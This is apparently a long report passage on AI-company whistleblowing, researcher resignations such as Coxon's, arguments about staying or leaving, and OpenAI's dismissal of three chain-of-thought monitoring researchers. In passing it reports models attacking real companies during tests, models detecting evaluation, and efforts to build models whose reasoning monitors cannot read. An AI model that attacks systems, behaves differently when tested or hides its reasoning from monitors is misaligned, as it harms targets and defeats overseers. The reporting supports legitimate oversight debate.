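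### Whether rewards bring better reports

The False Claims Act also pays whistleblowers. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the government recovers. One worry is that the money will attract people with weak cases or people who want revenge on a former boss.

In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (2021), Dey and her co-authors tested whether larger rewards mainly attract bad claims, using appeals-court decisions that made whistleblowing more financially rewarding. Higher incentives led to more lawsuits. Regulators spent longer investigating them, and the government joined a larger percentage. If the money had mainly attracted bad claims, the government would probably have joined a smaller percentage. Using the court decisions is a better design than simply comparing whistleblowers who were and weren't likely to receive a reward, although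 a court ruling can also affect lawsuits in other ways.

Dyck and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their fraud cases. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where government money is common and rewards are therefore available, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. But they also found that money helped explain why employees came forward, while a better reputation was generally a weak incentive except for journalists in large cases. In the 2007 version of their paper, they report no increase in frivolous suits.

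The typical reward would give an AI researcher little incentive to speak up. In the study of False Claims Act whistleblowers, the expected award was about $140,000, less than 6% of the hypothetical researcher's $2.5m. It would matter more to a junior employee with little equity, or to someone the company had already dismissed.

### What software engineers do about ethical concerns

Software engineers are more like AI researchers than hospital billing staff are, and they often object to work that is legal. For *It’s about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people, nearly all software practitioners, and interviewed 21 of them. They asked whether respondents had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, and what happened next. The most common concerns were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

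The respondents tried many tactics short of a public campaign. Some proposed technical fixes. One engineer noticed that rounding down map coordinates would wrongly deny some homeowners insurance, and suggested flagging borderline cases for a further check. The client did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Others presented an ethical concern as a business problem. One researcher, uneasy about software that picks a face out of a crowd, told his managers the team was too short-staffed to build it, and got them to settle for software that compares two photographs. A few deliberately did the work badly.

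Refusing outright sometimes worked. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told his manager he would not do it, even if he was disciplined or fired, and management reconsidered whether it needed the update. Senior people at companies with plenty of other work could more easily move to another project, but the original project generally continued.

What people felt able to do often depended on money. Some respondents said that savings, few debts or having no dependants made it easier to act, and one interviewee could do without the pay because he had inherited life insurance money from his father. Others mentioned children, high prices or, in one case, "Money". An interviewee said that Indian colleagues on H-1B visas often had to take whatever job they could get. Another had a contract that prevented his dismissal, but his director told him that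 the aid sector was small and his career in it was more or less over. The same threat would be easy to make in frontier AI, which has even fewer employers.

Hostile managers made it harder to raise a concern, but friendly ones sometimes did too. One interviewee found it easier to object because he worked remotely and cared less about his manager's opinion. Caring about a manager's opinion is a more ordinary version of the loyalty that Coxon saw at Anthropic, and changing vesting schedules would not remove it.

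The result also depended on what people objected to. Companies often fixed bugs willingly because they wanted a working product anyway, but objections to an entire business had no effect. A man at a payday lender said that raising his concern would have amounted to asking the founders to close the company. An AI researcher who reports a failed safety test is objecting to a flaw in the product, and the company may welcome the report. If she thinks nobody should be building superintelligence, her position is much like that of the man at the payday lender, and a better complaints procedure won't help her much.

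The respondents had mixed experiences of how replaceable they were. One turned down a contract and the company hired somebody else, which left him thinking he should have taken the job and done it badly. Another believed his project had ended when he left because nobody else there could write the software. A third heard that a client had cancelled the project after he resigned. These are anecdotes from people who had reason to remember their departures as important.

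Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so we can't use the study to estimate how common such concerns are or how often people act on them. Only one interviewee worked for a large technology company at the time. Many were contractors or worked for businesses outside the technology industry. A researcher with $3m in the bank may not share their fear of missing a rent payment, but could share their fear of a bad reference or a lost visa.

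Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area by smartphone in mid-2024. More than half had at some point regretted the social effects of a project at their current company. Miklian and Hoelscher also asked the developers what they would do if they felt pressure at work to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that someone could use to spy on citizens. 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the matter further.

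The 74% should be interpreted cautiously, because many security features can serve both good and bad purposes, and a developer may sincerely think this one is worth building. The authors suggest that people comply because of job pressure, a sense of duty or the belief that someone else will do it, but the answers don't show which reason applied. The sample was also not random, and the question was hypothetical. The percentage who refused could well be lower in a real dispute, since refusing in a survey has no consequences.

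Only 11% of developers at large firms thought their product was currently doing more harm than good, compared with 38% at small start-ups. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that people at large firms may be more careful about admitting harm, but start-ups may simply make riskier products.

### What staff at AI companies have reported

There is much less data on the companies that train frontier models. Gantt refers to an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic expressed worry about their employers' approach, but he gives no figures. He probably means a report by Gladstone AI, which the State Department had commissioned to study the national security risks of advanced AI, though that report can only loosely be called a survey.

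Gladstone's staff spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and published some of their concerns anonymously. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, describes one person who thought their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain the system it expected to build soon. Gladstone did not ask a representative group a standard set of questions, so nobody can estimate from these conversations what share of staff are worried.

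Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of those who shared concerns in these conversations were weighing the likelihood that they would lose their influence over future decisions if they went public. Harris did not mention equity. People may prefer to tell an interviewer that they are protecting their influence rather than their shares, and they would lose both if they lost the job. Still, his account agrees with Barnes's, and the fear of losing influence would remain a reason for silence even if a company paid out every share on the day an employee left.

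The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed a more systematic survey with Coventry University and has promised a report. The survey is open to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division, and covers what concerns they might raise and what stops them. Respondents don't have to name their employer. The anonymity should encourage honest answers but makes it difficult to confirm who is answering. AIWI plans to check this partly with questions only an insider could easily answer. Respondents will probably include a higher proportion of people with a grievance, or of people who already trust AIWI, than the workforce as a whole.

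AIWI also reviewed six cases of publicly known AI and technology whistleblowers. In all six, the employees tried internal channels before going outside, and AIWI says some change at the company followed. One case is that of Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out after a dispute over a research paper on AI ethics. The pattern is encouraging, but cases in which nothing changed are less likely to become well known, and it is hard to tell how much of each change the company would have made anyway.

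### Whether pay changes what people believe

Most of this research assumes that an employee knows about a problem and is deciding whether to say so. But the novelist Upton Sinclair wrote that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. If this is true of AI researchers, some of them stay quiet without fear because they have persuaded themselves that there is nothing to report, and a survey about barriers to speaking up would miss them.

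Laboratory experiments show that self-interest can affect sincere judgements. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer gave participants the papers from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000. Each participant played one side and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. When participants learned their side only after reading the papers, the gap shrank to about $7,000, and 6% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their sides from the start.

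The participants had good reason to guess accurately, but knowing which side they were on changed how they read the evidence. Something similar could happen to a researcher who joins a frontier company and only then thinks hard about whether anyone should be building its product.

People's private opinions can shift along with their public ones. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked participants to value a company while acting for one side of a sale. Their valuations favoured that side, even when the experimenters rewarded them for objective private judgements. *Self-Persuasion* (2022), by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, found the same tendency outside the laboratory. At international debating competitions, debaters who had to argue for a randomly chosen side became more convinced of facts that supported it.

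None of these experiments lasted for years or involved millions of dollars. They make Sinclair's claim plausible but don't show how large the effect is at OpenAI or Anthropic. A good test would record researchers' views before they joined a company and again several years later, and compare them with similar people who went elsewhere. Comparing AI developers with the public would not be enough. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) found that the two groups differ significantly in their values and ideology, but those differences may well have existed before the developers were hired.

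The crude version of Sinclair's claim, that high pay simply stops people from believing their work is dangerous, is very hard to reconcile with what well-paid AI staff openly say. Anthropic pays Hubinger, but his estimate is no lower than the wider field's. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

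A researcher can think AI is dangerous and still keep her salary. Anthropic hires people to work on the danger, and a belief that AI will be enormously powerful is good for the value of any company that builds it. Her income is threatened if she concludes that she should stop doing the work. Self-interest would therefore affect her judgment more on questions such as whether her employer is more responsible than its rivals, whether her own work makes much difference, or whether someone worse would take her place. The evidence on all of these is poor, so she can easily settle on answers that justify staying.

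A researcher may be right that her presence helps, even if that is the comfortable answer for her, and people who have left AI companies have their own reasons to believe that leaving was necessary. Sinclair's remark is a reason to check an argument more carefully when the person making it benefits from the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### From fraud to predicted harm

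Unlike most fears about advanced AI, fraud and unsafe workplaces usually break a law, and an outsider can verify them. An inspector can check whether a factory's fire exit is locked, but not whether a future model will escape human control. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos could use violations and penalties to judge whether the additional complaints had merit, but there is no similar test for a warning about extinction.

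Legal protection also depends on whether the danger breaks an existing law, as the "Right to Warn" signatories complained. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that California's general whistleblower law does not cover serious public dangers that break no law. Some newer laws go further, but an employee who relies on the general law could expose a real danger and have less protection than a colleague who reported a minor accounting offence.

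The finding that applies most easily to AI researchers is that more people are willing to risk their jobs when they have less to lose. There is no obvious reason why this should hold for factory workers but not for AI researchers, although it would take far more money to make a difference for them, and a foreign researcher also needs to keep her visa. Rewards are harder to adapt to AI. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers from money that the government recovers, but preventing a catastrophe doesn't recover any money. A fixed payment could solve that problem, but someone would still have to decide which warnings deserved it.

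The research on stock options applies to some disclosures better than others. Revealing a fraud lowers the share price because investors learn something new. Anthropic had already warned investors of existential risks in its prospectus, and the shares still rose on the first day. An employee who repeats that warning in general terms probably does little harm to her own wealth. If she reveals that the company concealed a serious incident or skipped a promised test, the price could fall sharply, and her position would be much closer to that of employees at the misreporting firms.

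Disputed predictions also make it harder to know when to speak up. An employee who finds that her company keeps two sets of accounts can be fairly sure that something is wrong. A researcher who thinks the next model is too dangerous to train will have intelligent colleagues who disagree, and she may be mistaken. She could lose her job and several million dollars over a danger that never appears, or keep both by deciding that the evidence is not yet strong enough. Because the evidence is uncertain, she can decide this in good faith and still be influenced partly by the money.

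## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the argument over quitting or staying, 2026

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted the statements from Hubinger and Marks, had spent about three years making AI models more capable. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, images and code. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* Four months later, aged 27, he announced on X that he had resigned.

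Coxon posted the announcement on 8 September 2026. Nolan gives the day as Monday, but it was a Tuesday, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) report.

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) contains the full text. He thought American companies had become more likely to agree on a slower pace since July, when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He said preventing a global race was harder and might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment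 to call for different conditions", but he did not ask them to resign.

Coxon first tried, briefly, to act from inside Anthropic. Mint reports that he took his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to a safety job there, but decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He also talked to Daniel Kokotajlo, his former colleague at OpenAI, who told him that quitting was the right decision.

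Coxon's specific complaints about Anthropic were milder than the headlines suggested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip oversight steps. He also said that models now detect when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Axios called him a whistleblower, but he had not revealed a broken rule or a hidden incident. He mainly revealed that senior people expressed more fear in private than to the press.

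### What leaving cost him

Coxon left before Anthropic's six-month cliff, so he kept none of the equity it had granted him. The size of the grant is not public. If it vested on the same schedule as the hypothetical researcher's, he could have kept an eighth of it by waiting until November, when Anthropic listed its shares. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that warnings of extinction are marketing.

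But Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, which probably made it easier to give up the Anthropic grant. He has not disclosed what the equity is worth. Under the exit terms OpenAI used until 2024, a former employee who accused the company of gambling with people's lives could have lost their equity, but OpenAI is not known to have threatened Coxon's.

At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he had not given up his shares. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, and he agreed that it was "blood money". NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. After people mocked him on social media, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, which he did not name, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

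The shares are weak evidence that he was insincere about the danger. A ban on improving AI models would probably make OpenAI less valuable, so he was arguing against his own financial interest. But by keeping them he would profit from work he had called reckless, and Reich was right that he lost some moral authority as a result.

### What followed

Within about a day, the post had more than 115 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that people had been saying much the same for years. A columnist for Fortune (2026) suggested that worries about data centres and jobs had made the public more willing to listen, and that Hubinger's quick agreement had made the warning seem more serious. She also thought Coxon needed to provide more information and "receipts".

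The Wall Street Journal had reported Coxon's resignation by the same evening, with details of his background, which suggests he had talked to the newspaper beforehand to prepare the publicity. A researcher who quits without telling the press first probably would not get the same attention.

We can trace the statements from Hubinger and Marks to Coxon more confidently than any other effect, because both men were replying to him. Nolan notes that several researchers had already left AI companies with public warnings, but this time senior people who were staying confirmed part of what the departing researcher said. Coxon's resignation therefore led two colleagues to speak publicly, and they might not have written anything that week if he had quietly moved to a safety team.

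His influence on politics is harder to judge. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, where executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also appeared under oath. According to news.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026), he told the council that the companies were being extremely reckless and that some kind of slowdown at the frontier might be necessary. The invitation certainly resulted from his resignation, but the council was already considering AI safety bills and might well have held a hearing without him.

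Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development four days after Coxon's post, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei would have had enough reason to write the essay without Coxon's post. More than 1,300 employees had already signed the July letter about slowing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training after their models attacked real companies. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published the essay or how strongly he worded it.

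Nobody has shown that the resignation stopped or delayed a model. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Coxon joined protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters and accused the company of planning to let its models develop their own successors as early as 2027. By then he had doubts about his choice. He told the Stanford audience that he was "not sure I made the right decision in leaving" and might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back.

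He also said at Stanford that AI companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of employees. He meant this as a criticism, but if he is right, the companies worry about losing staff, and those who stay have some power because they could still leave.

### Two resignations in February

Mrinank Sharma had led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse of its models. In a resignation letter he posted on X in February 2026, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and several other connected crises. According to the website Future Humanism, he said he had often seen people at the company struggle to act on their values, and that employees were under constant pressure to neglect what mattered most. He did not say which decisions at Anthropic he had in mind, so the company had little to answer or change.

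Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week, after two years there. She explained why in an essay for The New York Times. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and she feared that the company would eventually exploit what users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs. She didn't object to all advertising, but she proposed other ways to pay for free access and suggested independent control over how the company used people's conversations.

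Hitzig's objection was the easiest of the three for an employer to meet, because OpenAI could have changed or dropped one product. Coxon objected to the race itself, which put him in much the same position as the payday lender's employee in Widder and colleagues' study. Unsurprisingly, he thought speaking to the public would do more than speaking to his managers.

### The case for staying

Before joining Anthropic in November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a frank defence of working there. The company had hired him to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thinks the technology AI companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that none would be allowed to build it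 in a wiser world. He and Coxon largely agree about the danger but disagree about what an individual employee should do about it.

Carlsmith starts with the influence an AI company can have by setting a good example in how it tests for danger, giving the public credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefit outweighs the harm it does by intensifying the race. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, but he doesn't think the decision depends on it, because a person can do good in an organisation that does harm overall. He believes that some safety researchers are right to work at companies he considers worse than Anthropic.

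Someone who wants governments to restrain AI might still think she should leave, since the companies have reason to resist it. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important. But a pause is useful partly because it gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, and some of them need to do that research. He also expected to learn a great deal at Anthropic. He had spent years writing about how to solve the alignment problem and wanted to see what his ideas were missing in practice.

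Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes a more modest case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a company that is in a hurry and mostly indifferent to the risk, where about ten concerned employees might still carry out safety measures that demand little of the company and that management will tolerate. His argument depends on someone developing those measures before a dangerous model exists, because ten people cannot invent everything at the last minute.

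These arguments are strongest for safety researchers. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so staying would have needed a different defence. He could have argued that Anthropic was safer than its rivals and that the world would be better off if it stayed ahead. Carlsmith says that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may do it anyway. People at every company in the race can reason the same way, but the companies can't all be the most responsible.

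Employees' influence from inside a company is also hard to verify. Hubinger says Anthropic is trying its best. He is in a much better position to know than an outsider, but he also has more reason to think so. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. An employee who stays to influence that decision is betting that managers will listen when they have the most to lose by doing so.

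### The case for leaving

Some people think it is wrong to take part in harmful work even if refusing changes nothing. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare. A laboratory that develops such weapons offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. Someone who considered only the consequences would tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the important fact that George would be giving his working life to a project he rejects.

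Coxon's remark about complicity is similar. An AI researcher could accept that her resignation would not slow anything down and still refuse to help build something she thinks might kill everyone. Carlsmith takes this kind of objection seriously but judges that safety work at an AI company can be right on these grounds too. He and Coxon disagree partly about whether someone who works on safety at Anthropic is helping to run the race or trying to make it less dangerous, though such a person is probably doing some of both.

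A respected safety researcher also makes the company look more trustworthy. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* calls this "safety-washing" and argues that it helps AI companies recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and win customers. Carlsmith accepts that his joining would imply some approval of Anthropic, and he published his criticisms partly to make clear how far that approval goes, though few of Anthropic's customers will have read them.

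Safety research can also make a company's products better. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers contributed so much to AI's capabilities over the past decade that the distinction between alignment and capabilities work has lost most of its meaning. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about alignment helped develop the method, and it was a large part of what made ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Moving from pretraining to a safety team might therefore have slowed the race by less than Coxon hoped.

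The belief that a responsible company should win the race is also open to question. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns about conflict and extreme concentrations of power as well as accidents and misuse. Even a company with good intentions could lock in its own values. A researcher whose main worry is a single group gaining too much power would not be much reassured if that group were her own colleagues.

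The experiments on self-interest and judgement suggest that people who stay may also come to see things as their employer does. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Carlsmith hoped to protect himself by publishing his main views before he joined and staying in touch with people who disagreed. He also planned to live so that he could comfortably leave or see his equity lose its value. But he refused to promise that his views would not move closer to his colleagues', because his colleagues might be right.

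Deciding in advance what would be a reason to leave could help researchers. Carlsmith said one reason would be finding that he could no longer write in public as he wanted. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes leaving over particular contract terms that the writer could not accept "in good conscience". Friends who have seen a written list of conditions can ask about it, though the list doesn't stop someone from finding excuses later.

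Anthropic let Carlsmith keep a good deal of freedom to speak. He needs approval for public writing about his own work there, but can write about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He agreed to tell the communications staff what he planned to publish. He negotiated these terms before he accepted the job, when he had the most bargaining power, and he was already a well-known writer. A new graduate might not think to ask for the same terms and probably could not get them.

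A researcher who leaves has more time to speak and less need to worry about offending colleagues. She is still bound by confidentiality, so she can't publish most of the evidence the Fortune columnist wanted. But her knowledge of how the companies work remains useful, and funders may be more willing to support a new safety organisation, such as METR once was, if its founder has worked at a frontier company. Carlsmith also accepts that Anthropic already employs a worryingly large share of the people who work on AI safety. If they share the same blind spots or are reluctant to criticise the company, there may be too few experts elsewhere to notice.

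### What a replacement changes

Many people who stay in a job they have doubts about say that someone else would do it if they left. This is partly true of most jobs, but how much it matters depends on who would replace them.

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a researcher speeds up a project by ten days a year and her replacement would speed it up by eight. Her leaving would slow the project by two days a year. Suppose also that the company will decide this year whether to delay a risky training run by 60 days to do more tests. If her presence makes the delay 1 percentage point more likely, staying adds an average of 0.6 days of delay, so she would slow the project more by leaving. At 5 percentage points, staying adds an average of three days, so she would slow it more by staying. The two options are equal at about 3.3 percentage points.

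Her replacement might also argue for the delay, so only the difference between them counts. People often forget this and assume that someone else would do the harmful part of their job equally well but that nobody else would raise their concerns. That can be true if the replacement is as skilled but less careful, as many safety-minded employees fear. But it needs some evidence, especially at a company like Anthropic, where many applicants are also worried about AI.

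The table repeats the calculation for two other invented researchers.

| Researcher | Speeds the project up by | Replacement would speed it up by | Leaving slows it by | Extra chance of a 60-day delay that would justify staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capabilities researcher | 10 days a year | 8 days | 2 days | 3.3 percentage points |
| Very scarce capabilities researcher | 40 days a year | 15 days | 25 days | 42 percentage points |
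| Safety researcher whose work also improves the product | 3 days a year | 2 days | 1 day | 1.7 percentage points |

Scarcity makes both the researcher's work and her refusal count for more, because nobody else could do as much of the work. The company would lose 25 days if she left, so it should be willing to give up more to keep her than to keep an ordinary colleague, and she may be able to win the delay while staying. But if she stays without using that bargaining power, she speeds up the project by much more than her replacement would, and "someone else would do it" is a poor excuse. Researchers whom companies have offered hundreds of millions of dollars can least plausibly use that excuse.

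The calculation also changes if she considers the whole industry. Anthropic might replace her with someone from OpenAI, which would then need a replacement of its own. If she leaves the industry, its loss depends on how good the last person hired in this chain is and how long the jobs stay empty. If she moves to a rival, the industry loses very little. Coxon's skills stayed in the industry when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May, and left it when he resigned in September, at least for now.

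The value of a day of delay also varies. Sixty days of testing before a dangerous training run might prevent a disaster, while two days of slower research spread over a year probably would not. A researcher who trusts her company more than its rivals might think that slowing it down does harm. If the safety researcher in the table quit, the company would also lose her safety work, which could easily matter more than one day of delay.

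These numbers leave out publicity, which was nearly all of Coxon's effect. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher", and he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so the company probably lost little when he left. The two statements he drew from his colleagues and the 115 million views helped his cause far more than a few days of slower pretraining. But newspapers are unlikely to give a tenth resignation as much space as the first few.

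### Refusing without resigning

The week Coxon left, people in AI safety were also debating an alternative to quitting or going along with the work. A researcher could stay, refuse the tasks she thought harmful, and let the company decide whether to fire her. Supporters thought "they fired him because he refused" would make a better headline than another resignation. They also expected managers to hesitate, because firing a respected colleague over a moral objection would damage the rest of the team's trust, and as long as she stayed, nobody less scrupulous would take her place.

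The critics mainly replied that the company would probably not fire her. It could give her harmless work, stop inviting her to important meetings and wait for a mistake that would justify dismissal. She would then have lost her influence without making headlines, and the company would have chosen when she left. If she resigned, she could choose the time and be the first to explain her reasons.

Outsiders also find a resignation easier to understand. Anyone can see that Coxon left, but almost nobody can check an employee's claim that she is refusing harmful work. She may find it hard to tell herself, because most jobs at an AI company aren't clearly harmful or harmless, and someone who enjoys her salary and colleagues could gradually narrow her idea of what she ought to refuse. If she instead refuses all work until the company stops training models, it can say that it dismissed her for not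 working.

Refusal seems most promising when the task is specific and other people can see why someone might object to it, as with the engineer who refused to rush an update to hospital software. It works poorly for pretraining, because the objection is to the whole job. To refuse every harmful task, Coxon would have had to refuse nearly everything Anthropic had hired him to do. His realistic alternatives were to join a safety team, organise his colleagues or leave.

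### Why Rotblat's colleagues stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, faced a similar choice at Los Alamos, where American and British scientists were building the first atomic bombs. He described it in a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Leaving the bomb project*. He had opposed using science to build such a weapon, but had persuaded himself that Britain and its allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, so he no longer had a reason to be there and asked to leave.

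The security service had compiled a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He refuted most of it, but had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The first test of the bomb came less than seven months later, and there is no sign that his departure delayed it.

The reason Rotblat heard most often for staying after the German threat disappeared was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and planned to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Some were willing to wait longer, because they thought the bomb would end the war with Japan and save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would harm their careers. Rotblat thought all of these people were a minority, and that most scientists on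 the project were content to let others decide what happened to their work.

This is one man's recollection, and he had reason to think well of his own decision. By his account, career fears kept people at Los Alamos even though they had no equity to lose. They needed references and university jobs after the war, and the physicists who would provide them were on the same project. AI researchers have the same problem, and they also have unvested shares to lose.

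The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether to leave. Rotblat had joined because of a rival, and he learned at a definite moment that the rival had dropped out. OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies are still trying to build more capable AI, so a researcher at Anthropic who accepts his reasoning could consistently stay. But most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed after their original reason had gone, and the thoughtful ones had found new reasons. Someone who tells herself that she works at an AI company only because of its competitors could ask what she would do if they agreed to stop.

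Because Rotblat kept his promise of silence, his departure could not persuade anyone else at Los Alamos. He moved into medical physics and gained influence later by helping to found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss disarmament. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Coxon does not expect to have that long. In November he told the news agency AFP that he would ideally do safety research, but he thought there was not enough time and only political action would slow the companies down.

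## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, 2026

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, about three weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The three had been trying to change OpenAI from within. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. They called this a pretext and said the company had punished them for raising safety concerns and working with outside researchers. Two months later, the public evidence doesn't show who is right.

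### What the three were working on

Balesni and Korbak specialised in monitoring how AI models reason. Many recent models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People can read these steps for signs that a model plans to cheat or deceive. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, the two men led a paper arguing that companies should preserve people's ability to monitor models this way. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

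Monitoring of this kind stops working if a model does most of its reasoning without writing it down. In summer 2026, some employees of AI companies were discussing efforts to build such models. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI gave him permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

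Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni says he also worked on the investigation. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outsiders. METR's report in late August revealed the scale of the attack and contributed to Coxon's decision to resign.

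Wang also worked on safety, and she had signed the July letter asking for slower AI development. All three had criticised the industry publicly. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI had tolerated much of this criticism, which is weak evidence against the idea that it dismissed them for public criticism alone.

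### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI nevertheless treated the report as a possible leak of design details, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, and within weeks began looking for the source.

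Security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some other employees, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set these chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2pm, and dismissed them. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

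The three describe different grounds for their dismissals.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking; he used disappearing messages | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way and through unapproved channels; he used disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
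| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

Korbak wrote in his first post that OpenAI had given him no details of what he had said or done, and nothing in writing. The Journal later reported that company leaders had cited the disappearing messages. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI objected to how he communicated without identifying any particular message.

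### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety evaluators work inside it, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models. They also wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to remain free to talk openly with researchers elsewhere. Because the limits on such contact seemed to be shifting, they asked for clear rules so that staff would not have to guess.

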